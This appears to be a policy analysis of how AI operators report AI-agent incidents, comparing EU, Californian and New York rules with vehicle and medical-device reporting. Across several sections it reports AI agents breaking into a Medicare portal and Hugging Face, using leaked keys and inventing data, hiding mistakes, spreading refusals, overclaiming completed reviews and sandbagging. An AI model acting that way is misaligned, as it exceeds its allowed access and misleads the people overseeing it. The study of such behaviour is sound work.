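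| New York, RAISE Act | California's definition | The developer's determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | \$1 million, then \$3 million for repeat violations |

Sidhu and colleagues set out the triggers for the three laws, and The Next Web gives the code's limits of five and 15 days. New York's deadline, recipient and penalties come from Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the act in December 2025. The legislature later amended the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

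New York's 72-hour deadline may not be much stricter than California's 15 days. A developer could investigate for a month before determining that an incident had occurred, and still meet the deadline by reporting within three days of that determination. The EU code avoids part of this problem because it also covers cases where the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause.

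Both EU rules allow staged reports. Under Article 73, a company can submit an incomplete initial report and complete it later. The code requires an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 73 will probably have little effect for some time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also notes that many AI agents aren't high-risk systems, because the category depends largely on what a system is for. The Act lists eight areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice, and also covers safety components of certain products. A general research assistant may not fall under any of these, even if it can break into a server.

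The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. California's maximum of \$1 million is about what OpenAI spends on two days of reviewing its records. The operator in the earlier example would lose \$2 million through bad publicity if it reported, and has a 20% chance of being discovered if it doesn't. Discovery would cost it \$3 million, including California's maximum fine, so silence costs \$600,000 on average and the operator stays quiet. For a company with \$10 billion in turnover, the European maximum is \$300 million, and silence could cost \$60 million on average. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a thirtieth of it would still make reporting cheaper than silence.

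### The Medicare break-in under each rule

OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August 2026. If it knew no earlier and each rule had applied from that date, the results would have been as follows:

| Rule | Did it require a report? | Deadline, had it applied | Who would have received the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No. The duties for high-risk systems didn't apply yet, and the research agent probably wasn't one | 27 August | An authority in an EU country |
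| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The AI Office in Brussels |
| SB 53 | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI | 27 August | The Office of Emergency Services in California |
| RAISE Act | No. It wasn't in force, and its definition is the same as California's | 15 August | The Department of Financial Services in New York |

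Each of these dates is at least two weeks before OpenAI's email of 10 September. But none of the four recipients is Services Australia, the only party that could repair the server. A report to Brussels on 17 August would have helped Services Australia only if an official in Brussels had passed it on, which would have added another uptake lag. Rules about AI agents that enter other people's systems should require reports to go to the system's owner as well as the responsible regulator.

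The European case depends on whether the breach was serious. It involved running instructions on a government server, but the portal held only aggregate statistics. OpenAI has reported a weaker case, though. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that the company had filed a serious incident report about the German wiki. Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, argues that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't obviously meet the Act's definition. The Commission hasn't disclosed when the report arrived or which article it came under, so the filing isn't evidence that the European deadline works.

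Hennis thinks the filing may have been easier because of a line in the code, in which signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A regulator gives up nothing by including this line, and it makes reporting less risky in doubtful cases, although it can't prevent press coverage.

Australia had no reporting duty for AI incidents at the time and still has none. A duty to notify the affected agency within 72 hours of learning of an incident would have saved 26 of the 92 days in the Medicare case. The legislation planned for 2027 would also need to cover foreign companies that have no contract with the victim.

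### Why incidents in testing fall through

Laws about AI products mostly begin to apply when a product reaches the market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exemption is reasonable for a model that stays in the laboratory, but AI agents can get out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the July attack began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, with controls that should have isolated the models from the internet. A lawyer could argue that the exemption covered these evaluations because the models were supposed to stay isolated.

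SB 53 has no such general exemption, but it doesn't require developers to report deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, they would have to report tests that had worked as planned. The exclusion wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer during an ordinary hacking test. The developer would have to report that deception only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage.

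Under definitions based on harm, what counts as an incident also depends on luck. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a UK AISI test in which AI agents created fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, so no harm followed. If a busier maintainer had accepted it, the same behaviour might have become a reportable incident. For a principal that wants to predict what AI agents will do next, the attempt is almost as informative as a success.

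An early version of New York's law was even narrower, covering only incidents connected with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or \$1 billion in damage. None of OpenAI's known incidents in the summer of 2026 came close to that threshold. By contrast, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events that nearly caused harm. The EU code takes a middle position. Hennis finds that it requires companies to reconsider their safety measures after some near misses, but not to report those near misses.

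The case for narrow definitions is that regulators have limited time, and a vague duty to report near misses could produce thousands of trivial reports. Basing the duty on what the AI agent did would avoid some of these. The rule could, for example, require an operator to report whenever an AI agent enters or changes a system that belongs to somebody else, or deliberately tries to get round its controls. The operator can check this in its own records without estimating the harm, and the rule would apply whether the agent was in training, under test or working for a customer. It would have covered the Medicare portal, Hugging Face and the fake identities. The wiki is a harder case, because anyone could edit it.

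### OpenAI's own framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for some of what the laws leave out, together with six case reports. Misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos* (2026), the framework covers unauthorised actions, coordination between models, attempts to evade oversight and failures of safeguards, in training and testing as well as in use. It therefore has a much lower threshold for reporting than any of the laws.

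Any OpenAI employee can flag a case of unexpected model behavior. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide whether to publish, and disagreements can go to OpenAI's safety advisory group and then to management. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for publication. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, go on a slow track with no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track.

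These targets would have meant publishing a harmless case flagged on 12 August by 20 or 28 August, but the Medicare break-in would have had no target date. The framework is therefore fastest for incidents that affect nobody outside OpenAI.

Delaying publication is defensible, because a public report about an open security hole would invite attackers, but that isn't a good reason to delay a private notice to the victim. In the two-report example, a short first notice saves the most in the cases that take longest to investigate. Diario TI reports that legal, security and notification duties take priority over the framework when a case affects a third party. But where the law sets no deadline, this priority doesn't guarantee the victim notice by any particular date.

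An older document, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), may help explain what happened with Medicare. It covers security flaws that the company finds in other people's software. Staff validate each finding, a security engineer reviews it, and the notice usually goes to the owner's security address. The policy sets no deadline for this private notice and doesn't commit OpenAI to strict publication dates. This closely resembles the validation, the delay and the public tip-off mailbox in the Medicare case, though it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's staff were following the policy. The procedure is sensible for a researcher who has found a flaw that nobody has used, but it is too slow when a company's own AI agent has already used the flaw.

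The framework should still improve on OpenAI's earlier reporting. OpenAI admitted it had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It now intends to publish even before it fully understands a case, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

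The first six reports can't show whether the new targets are realistic, because they cleared a backlog. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that the earliest case dated from October 2025. OpenAI said that the six weren't a complete list and didn't show how often misalignment occurs. Nobody outside the company can check what it decided not to publish, and it faces no penalty for missing its targets.

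### Asking at regular intervals

If a reporting deadline starts when the operator learns of an incident, the principal won't hear about incidents that the operator hasn't found or is hiding. To help cover these, the principal can also ask for evidence on fixed dates. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) studies how to schedule such requests when the agent can withhold results but can't fake them.

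The main example is the American system for allocating donated livers. Sicker patients get priority, so transplant centres must regularly update their patients' test results. The sickest group needs an update every seven days, and the others every month, three months or year. Centres may also send updates in between. A study of official records found that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority, but wait until the end of the permitted period to report changes that lower it.

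Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez model a principal who makes a yes-or-no decision after two periods and wants it to match the true state at that time. The agent wants a "yes" whatever the state is. A test reveals the current state but lowers both sides' payoffs, and the agent sometimes learns the state by chance without one. If the agent were honest, the principal's requests wouldn't need to depend on earlier results. But a self-interested agent may run tests that nobody asked for and submit only the favourable results. When the principal hasn't asked for a test, it can't tell whether the agent has no result or is hiding one. They show that in such cases the principal should be more likely to ask again after a result that favoured the agent.

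A simplified example shows one reason for this. Suppose a customer will decide next quarter whether to keep using an operator's AI agent. The agent either respects its permissions or doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that this changes between quarters, perhaps because of a model update. The operator happens to learn of half of these changes, and won't run extra tests unless asked because they are too expensive. Keeping an agent that doesn't respect its permissions, or dropping one that does, costs the customer \$1 million.

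If the AI agent passed this quarter and the customer doesn't ask for another test, the operator will hide any bad news, so the customer will wrongly keep the agent 20% of the time. If the agent failed, the operator will pass on any good news, so the customer will wrongly drop the agent only 10% of the time, when it has improved and the operator hasn't noticed. A new test is therefore worth up to \$200,000 after a pass and \$100,000 after a failure. At a price of \$150,000, the customer should ask for one only after a pass.

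This conflicts with the common practice of checking operators less often once they have a clean record. The liver schedule fits the better rule because the patients with the highest priority need the most frequent updates. A regulator could still relax its schedule for an operator if inspectors, rather than the operator itself, had reported the good results.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. A stronger version would fix the dates and require a signed list of incidents, even if the list was empty. Omitting an incident would then make the signed list false, and inspectors could prove it. The operator should also have to list every test it ran, including those with unfavorable results, and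 inspectors could compare that list with protected logs.

The same problem arises when an outside evaluator writes the report. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can therefore still withhold some evidence by declining to confirm it, but Apollo may tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

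## Whether operators report on time

Companies seem to send most mandatory incident reports on time, at least for medical devices, where researchers have checked millions of them. But late reports are often months late, and a report sent on time can still leave out the worst part of what happened. No comparable count exists for AI agents, so the evidence has to come from other products and from the few AI incidents of 2026 whose dates are public.

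### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver watches the road. A company must consider reporting any crash in which the system was engaged during the 30 seconds before impact.

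NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines, which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Companies report less serious crashes of these systems monthly, including any with damage likely to exceed \$1,000.

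The five days in NHTSA's order run from "notice", which the order defines as information from any source and in any form, whether or not the company has verified it. A newspaper article or a lawsuit is enough. The company files whatever it knows by the deadline and, if it later learns something materially new, sends an update by the middle of the following month. New York's AI law, by contrast, lets the developer investigate until it has determined that an incident occurred.

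NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does less about crashes that a company hasn't found. It requires a company to pass on new information it receives, but not to look for more. The 2025 amendment also ended the duty to file a monthly report when there was nothing new. That saves paperwork, but a company that wants to hide a crash can now file nothing instead of a misleading report every month.

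A late, incomplete or false report can cost a company up to \$27,874 per violation per day, and up to about \$139 million for a related series of violations. One report that is 180 days late could therefore cost about \$5 million. Discovery is also probably more likely than for most incidents involving AI agents, because a serious crash usually leaves a damaged car, a police report and an insurance claim. Reporting duties should therefore be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else.

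### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes an inquiry the agency opened into Tesla on 19 August 2025. Tesla had filed numerous reports on crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. Under the version of the order then in force, most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Many arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

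NHTSA then sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists 123 reports. The agency's first question is when Tesla first received notice of each crash. The crash and report dates give the total delay, but the date of notice is needed to divide it into the detection lag, before Tesla received notice, and the disclosure lag, after it did, which is the only part that can break the rule.

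Tesla's explanation could describe three different situations. A faulty part in the car may have failed to transmit the crash data, in which case Tesla may not have known about the crash and may have broken no deadline. An employee may have known and waited, which would be a clear violation. In the hardest case, the data reached Tesla's servers but nobody realised that it described a crash. A revised version of the letter, also titled *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), suggests that this happened. NHTSA understood that some of Tesla's data sources hadn't been identifying incidents as intended, and that Tesla had later begun processing the older data.

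The order's definition of notice includes electronic information and vehicle reports, so a lawyer could argue that Tesla had notice as soon as the data arrived. If so, companies are responsible for reading what their products send them. The same question applies to AI agents. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in from the start, so a regulator using NHTSA's definition could argue that the deadline passed in June. The review deadline suggested in the last section for serious flags would settle this question if it also covered new logs.

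The two versions of the letter also differ on customer complaints. In September, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every reportable crash it had learned of from customers but hadn't reported. In October, it dropped that request and asked how Tesla handled complaints that its own data didn't confirm. It also asked Tesla to explain why it hadn't reported a crash that killed four people, which Tesla reportedly blamed on a drunk driver. Tesla's reply was due on 21 November 2025. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) still listed the inquiry as open in late April.

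The Tesla case exposes a flaw in the daily fine. If all 123 reports were late and NHTSA treated them as one related series, Tesla would reach the maximum penalty on the 41st day, and further delay would not increase the fine. Capping the fine for each report, rather than for the whole series, would preserve the incentive to report quickly when an operator has a large backlog.

The inquiry can't show how often Tesla reports late, because the letters don't compare the 123 reports with all the reports it filed. Outsiders can't easily work this out from NHTSA's public files either, because the files give only the month and year of each date. A reader can spot a report that took half a year but can't tell whether one took five days or ten.

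Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin had been involved in at least 14 incidents since June 2025, and that Tesla redacted every crash description as confidential. NHTSA still receives the full text, but witnesses and injured pedestrians can't compare the company's account with what they saw, so the regulator doesn't get corrections they might have offered.

### Cruise's punctual report

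General Motors' driverless taxi company, Cruise, reported a crash on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023, the car hit the woman in San Francisco after another vehicle threw her into its path. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise filed the required one-day report on 3 October. NHTSA later found that two of Cruise's reports had failed to disclose what happened after the impact.

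Cruise had the information in time. According to its consent order with NHTSA, Cruise gave the agency a video of the crash and its aftermath on 3 October, before filing the report. A short deadline therefore can't explain the omission, and someone at the agency could have spotted it by comparing the written account with the video.

Cruise agreed to pay a \$1.5 million penalty almost a year later. It also had to submit a plan for improving its reports (Fortune, 2024) and meet with the agency every quarter for at least two years (Motor Authority, 2024). In November 2024 it accepted a \$500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report, under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month.

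The fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. California revoked its licence to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars. These losses may frighten other companies into being candid, but they are hard to interpret as a penalty for incomplete reporting. California's regulators also said that the cars were a danger to the public, so Cruise might have lost the licence even if its report had been complete.

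An AI incident can get worse after the first mistake. An operator could truthfully report that its AI agent had entered a server but omit that the agent then copied files or came back the next day. So a reporting form should include a separate question about what the agent did after first getting in, and require the operator to write "unknown" where it can't answer.

### Medical devices

American medical device makers must normally report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning about it. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (BMJ, 2025), Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues checked about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

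| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Among reports with usable dates, 84% met the deadline, but about two-thirds of the late ones took more than six months. Delays this long look more like backlogs, or old complaints that somebody was late to recognise as reportable, much as Tesla describes its own case. If companies were just a little slow with their paperwork, most late reports should have arrived in the second month.

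Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. If late reports are similarly concentrated among a few AI developers, a regulator could remove much of the delay by auditing those developers instead of shortening everyone's deadline.

The study has no group of manufacturers without a duty to report, so it can't show how many reports the duty produced. It also leaves out events that manufacturers never reported. And it relies on the dates in the reports, so a late report can look punctual if the manufacturer misstates when it learned of the event. The share of reportable events that reached the FDA on time is therefore probably lower than 84%.

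### Who confesses to pollution

The best evidence on leniency comes from the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which lowers fines for firms that disclose their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied facilities that used the policy and found that recent inspections and other enforcement measures made facilities more likely to disclose, as did immunity from prosecution for the violations disclosed.

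This fits the condition from the section on penalties, $r \le ps$. An inspection makes discovery seem more likely, which raises $p$, while immunity lowers $r$. A regulator that offers leniency but rarely inspects lowers $r$ but does little to raise $p$. However, the agency doesn't choose inspection targets at random. If it inspects facilities it suspects, those facilities may disclose more because they have more to disclose, and statistical controls can correct for only part of this.

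Disclosure can also reduce later inspections. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected later. A firm could therefore disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found the same shift in inspections, but also found that the firms that disclosed went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so they may have deserved the lighter treatment.

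In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that firms disclosed with those the agency found. Disclosed violations were more likely to concern reporting failures and less likely to concern emissions, and the typical one was relatively minor. This is consistent with their earlier worry that firms would report moderate harms to draw attention away from serious ones, but it doesn't prove it, because an internal audit may find a missing form more easily than an illegal discharge.

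For AI agents, this suggests that leniency could produce many reports of fabricated citations and few of break-ins. A regulator should judge such a scheme by comparing the seriousness of what operators disclose with the seriousness of what inspectors and outsiders find. These studies deal mainly with whether firms disclose and offer much less evidence on how quickly they do so.

### What AI developers did in 2026

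Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 AI incidents from documents published through September 2026. The table combines the incidents that have dates with the cases from earlier sections, and separates the two lags where the public record allows. "Disclosed" means the first notice to the affected party or the public. Where the exact date is unclear, the table gives the latest possible one.

| Developer and incident | Event | Developer knew | Disclosed | Detection lag | Disclosure lag | Did outsiders find it first? |
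|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' message board in its software repository | From 12 May | Late May | By 26 August | About two weeks | Up to three months | No |
| OpenAI: leaked access key and invented figures | 15 May | Unknown | By end of September | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From 24 May | Weeks before 4 September | 5 September | Unknown | Weeks | Yes |
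| Three hacking attempts on data providers, two linked to OpenAI | 25 May to 21 June | Unknown | 23 September, by Transluce | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | No |
| OpenAI: New South Wales website | June | 29 September | About 1 October | 91 to 120 days | About 2 days | No |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 10 to 12 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1 day | Yes |
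| OpenAI: model's instructions to hide mistakes | Unknown | Six weeks after it began | By end of September | Six weeks | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic: first three break-ins | From April | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently not |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | Unknown | Probably after 30 July | 9 September | Unknown | Probably under six weeks | Apparently not |
| Anthropic: refusal that spread between agents | Unknown | Three days after it began | By end of September | Three days | Unknown | No |

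In the leaked-key case, OpenAI had asked a model for data on earnings in American counties. The model searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for access keys that people had exposed by mistake, and logged in with one. It still couldn't get the data, so it supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. In Anthropic's refusal case, an agent in a stress test declined to invent new techniques for misbehaving, and other agents that read its notes then declined too. The usual performance measures looked normal. The April date for Anthropic's break-ins comes from the Anadolu Agency, a news service.

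The shortest known disclosure lags are one day in the Hugging Face case and about two days in the New South Wales case. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI identified its own agents, and the New South Wales notice followed the public anger over Medicare. In the cases with longer lags, no outsider was yet asking questions. This pattern fits the environmental studies, in which pressure led to disclosure, but two quick notices are very little evidence.

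Fast disclosure is less valuable than it looks when outsiders found the incident first. When OpenAI identified itself on 21 July, Hugging Face had known about the attack for at least five days. Hugging Face learned from the notice who was responsible, which mattered, but not that an attack had happened. A regulator that ranks developers by disclosure lag should therefore separately list the incidents that outsiders found first.

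The message board is the most worrying entry because OpenAI didn't respond adequately to an internal warning. One of its teams saw problematic behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In this case, the delay in acting on the warning mattered more than the delay in detecting the behaviour. A duty to report to an outside principal might have forced someone senior to read the warning, although most current definitions of an incident wouldn't have covered a message board that had done no harm yet.

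Only four of the eleven rows have enough dates to estimate both lags, even roughly. Much of this gap would be filled if developers had to state when the incident happened, when a monitor first flagged it and when a person first read the flag. NHTSA had to open an inquiry to get the equivalent dates from Tesla.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed after its first notice. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, in July the company blamed them more on the test setup and operational mistakes than on misaligned models, partly because the models' reasoning had described the situation as a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. Its account of what had happened and which models had done it stayed the same. That supports the case for a quick notice that covers only events and leaves causes for later.

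In Lemieux and Abouzeid's inventory, every incident traced to a single developer involves OpenAI or Anthropic. Google appears through one of its Gemini models in a simulation, and Meta doesn't appear. This is weak evidence that Google's and Meta's AI agents behave better. The inventory leaves out incidents known only from press coverage, and it can only include behaviour that somebody noticed and disclosed, so a developer that searched or published less would have fewer entries.

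### Why report counts mislead

The number of reports a regulator receives is roughly

$$R = m \lambda d s$$

where $m$ is the number of runs, $\lambda$ the number of incidents per run, and $d$ and $s$ the chances of detection and disclosure from the opening section. An increase in $R$ could come from any of the four. The figures here are invented:

| What changed | Runs | Incidents per million runs | Share detected and disclosed | Reports |
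|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 10 | 20% | 20 |
| The AI agents became more dangerous | 10 million | 30 | 20% | 60 |
| Customers used them more | 30 million | 10 | 20% | 60 |
| The operator looked harder and disclosed more | 10 million | 10 | 60% | 60 |
| The AI agents became safer and the operator more candid | 10 million | 5 | 90% | 45 |

In the last row, the number of reports more than doubles while the number of incidents halves. Similarly, in the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more pollution under the new system while the plants polluted less.

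NHTSA warns that, in its own data, a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The agency doesn't require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel, so the 14 incidents in Austin can't show whether Tesla's taxis are safer or more dangerous than anyone else's. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the order is valuable for monitoring incidents, but that claims about comparative safety need more evidence.

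Changes to the reporting rules can also affect the number of reports. The 2025 amendment added a damage threshold for reporting some minor crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore be due to the new rules rather than fewer crashes.

Press coverage cannot replace mandatory reports. Abraham and colleagues found 75 incidents involving automated vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025 in a database built largely from news articles, with none in more than half of the months. When they compared this record with the collision reports that California requires, statistical models of the press record couldn't establish the risk without expert judgement. California also records how many miles the cars drive themselves, which makes it possible to calculate a collision rate. The equivalent for AI agents would be the number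 of runs, preferably broken down by the kind of access each agent had.

When reports increase, the number of serious incidents can help show whether agents are doing more harm or the operator is disclosing more, because serious incidents are harder to hide. Suppose an operator has 10 serious incidents, all of which become known, and 200 minor ones, of which it reports a fifth. The regulator receives 50 reports. If the agents become twice as dangerous, it receives 100, including 20 serious ones. If the operator instead reports twice as many of its minor incidents, the regulator receives 90, including only 10 serious ones. This method works better for cars than for AI agents, since even a break-in at a government agency can go unnoticed. For AI agents, a random audit of logs is a safer check.

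Regulators should also count incidents by the date they happened. On a chart by publication date, the backlog that OpenAI cleared with its first six misalignment reports would look like a sudden rise in incidents. A customer who reads such a chart and switches to the operator with the fewest reports may be choosing the one that searches its logs least. The switch would also give other operators a reason to publish less.

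## Whether an AI agent's own account can be relied on

An operator can report promptly and candidly and still mislead a principal, because it often learns what happened from the AI agent's own summary. Few people read every step of a run that lasts for hours; most read the closing report instead. If that report leaves out a break-in, the operator's notices to customers and regulators will leave it out too. When an operator reads only these summaries, the share of incidents it detects ($d$ in the opening section) can't exceed the share the summaries include.

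The operator is therefore in much the same position with its AI agent as a regulator is with the operator. Both oversee work they can't fully see, and both depend on a report from whoever did it.

### How often the accounts are wrong

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model could hold all the files in its working memory at once, and the prompt asked it to report what the review had covered. The researchers then checked the record of each run to see which files the model had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the record contained even one line unique to that file.

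The AI agents still skipped at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. They claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete, and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading. The last column of the table assumes that no complete review reported a gap.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Misleading | Complete reviews among reports that admitted no gap |
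|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 56% | 42% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 55% | 37% |

GPT-5.6-sol finished slightly more reviews than Claude Opus 5, but its clean reports deserve less trust because it almost never admitted a gap. An operator that can't check the work should therefore consider both how often a model succeeds and how often it admits failure. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the researchers' planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

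Reports from real work are also unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In one case, an agent claimed to have fixed a database with missing tables, but its repair routine discarded every command. The user found out only by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

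*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers about 16,000 episodes in which a developer objected to what an AI agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 22.58% of them, and its share grew over time even as such episodes became less common overall. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of user complaints were about AI agents that misreported their own actions. Both studies omit false accounts that nobody questioned.

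These figures show that when an AI agent doesn't mention a problem, that is weak evidence that there was none. They can't show how often a summary leaves out a serious incident, because an unread file is much less serious than a break-in.

### Three causes of a false account

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, describes a hypothetical coding agent that has put a bug in the software that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage but could be a mistake, and each would need a different response. An AI agent may likewise give a false account because it doesn't know what it did, because its training rewarded it for appearing successful, or because it is pursuing some other aim.

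Models often predict their own behaviour poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to do this in nine tests, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking it about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so the improvement probably didn't come from self-knowledge.

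A model can also learn a behavior before it can describe it accurately. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model trained to make choices according to random preferences scored 0.82 on the choices when its descriptions of those preferences scored about 0.25. Further training on the choices alone raised these scores to 0.92 and 0.83. Training can also make a model's descriptions less accurate. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to obey a constraint raised its compliance from 4% to about 90% in tests on 100 dishes, but made it worse at reporting the constraint.

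Ignorance is a weaker explanation for false accounts of particular actions, because the AI agent can usually see the record of those actions. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave a model logs in which a database query had never returned its results, followed by a question that only those results could answer. When he asked directly whether any data was missing, the model answered yes for all 110 logs he tested, though a model that always answered yes would have got the same score. When he let it answer the user's question without asking about missing data, 73 of 100 answers didn't mention that any was missing.

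Training is a likely cause of many of these omissions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward that gives a model credit for calling a program correct without proof, whether or not it is. Suppose the model earns one point for calling a program correct, and one point for calling it faulty only if it supplies a test that the program fails. If it can find such a test for 30% of faulty programs, it averages 0.3 points for honestly reporting that a program is faulty and one point for bluffing that it is correct. Yang and colleagues cite a real case in which a model that simulated software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. Its scores from an automated judge rose, but its accuracy didn't.

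There is less evidence that AI agents give false accounts to protect another aim. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a model that secretly changed an experiment it objected to and disclosed this only when asked directly.

The remedy for an inaccurate account depends on its cause. An AI agent that doesn't know what it did needs better access to its records, and urging it to be honest won't help. If training rewarded the appearance of success, the developer has to change the reward. If the agent has another aim, the operator needs checks that work without its cooperation. Asking the agent directly is an easy first step because a correct answer rules out ignorance, though a wrong answer leaves all three causes possible.

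### Honest reports and obedient actions

Most of the models in earlier sections end when the operator has reported and the principal has responded, but an AI agent usually goes on acting. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, therefore require a good set of rules to get the AI agent both to report honestly and then to do what it is supposed to do. They treat the agent's preferences as unknown, and these preferences can be just a compact description of how it consistently behaves.

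Let $t$ be the AI agent's true type, meaning its abilities and preferences, and $\hat t$ any type that it can pass itself off as. If it reports $\hat t$ and takes action $a$, it gets a reward $r(\hat t, a)$ on top of the value $u_t(a)$ that it places on the action itself. Leaving out uncertainty, the rules work if

$$u_t(a_t) + r(t, a_t) \ge u_t(a') + r(\hat t, a')$$

for every such $\hat t$ and every action $a'$ it is able to take, where $a_t$ is the action that the principal wants from type $t$. The condition has to cover lying and disobeying together. For example, an AI agent could pose as too weak to be dangerous, receive loose permissions, and then use the ability it had hidden.

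An AI agent can appear less capable than it is by failing a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but it can't pass a test that is beyond its ability.

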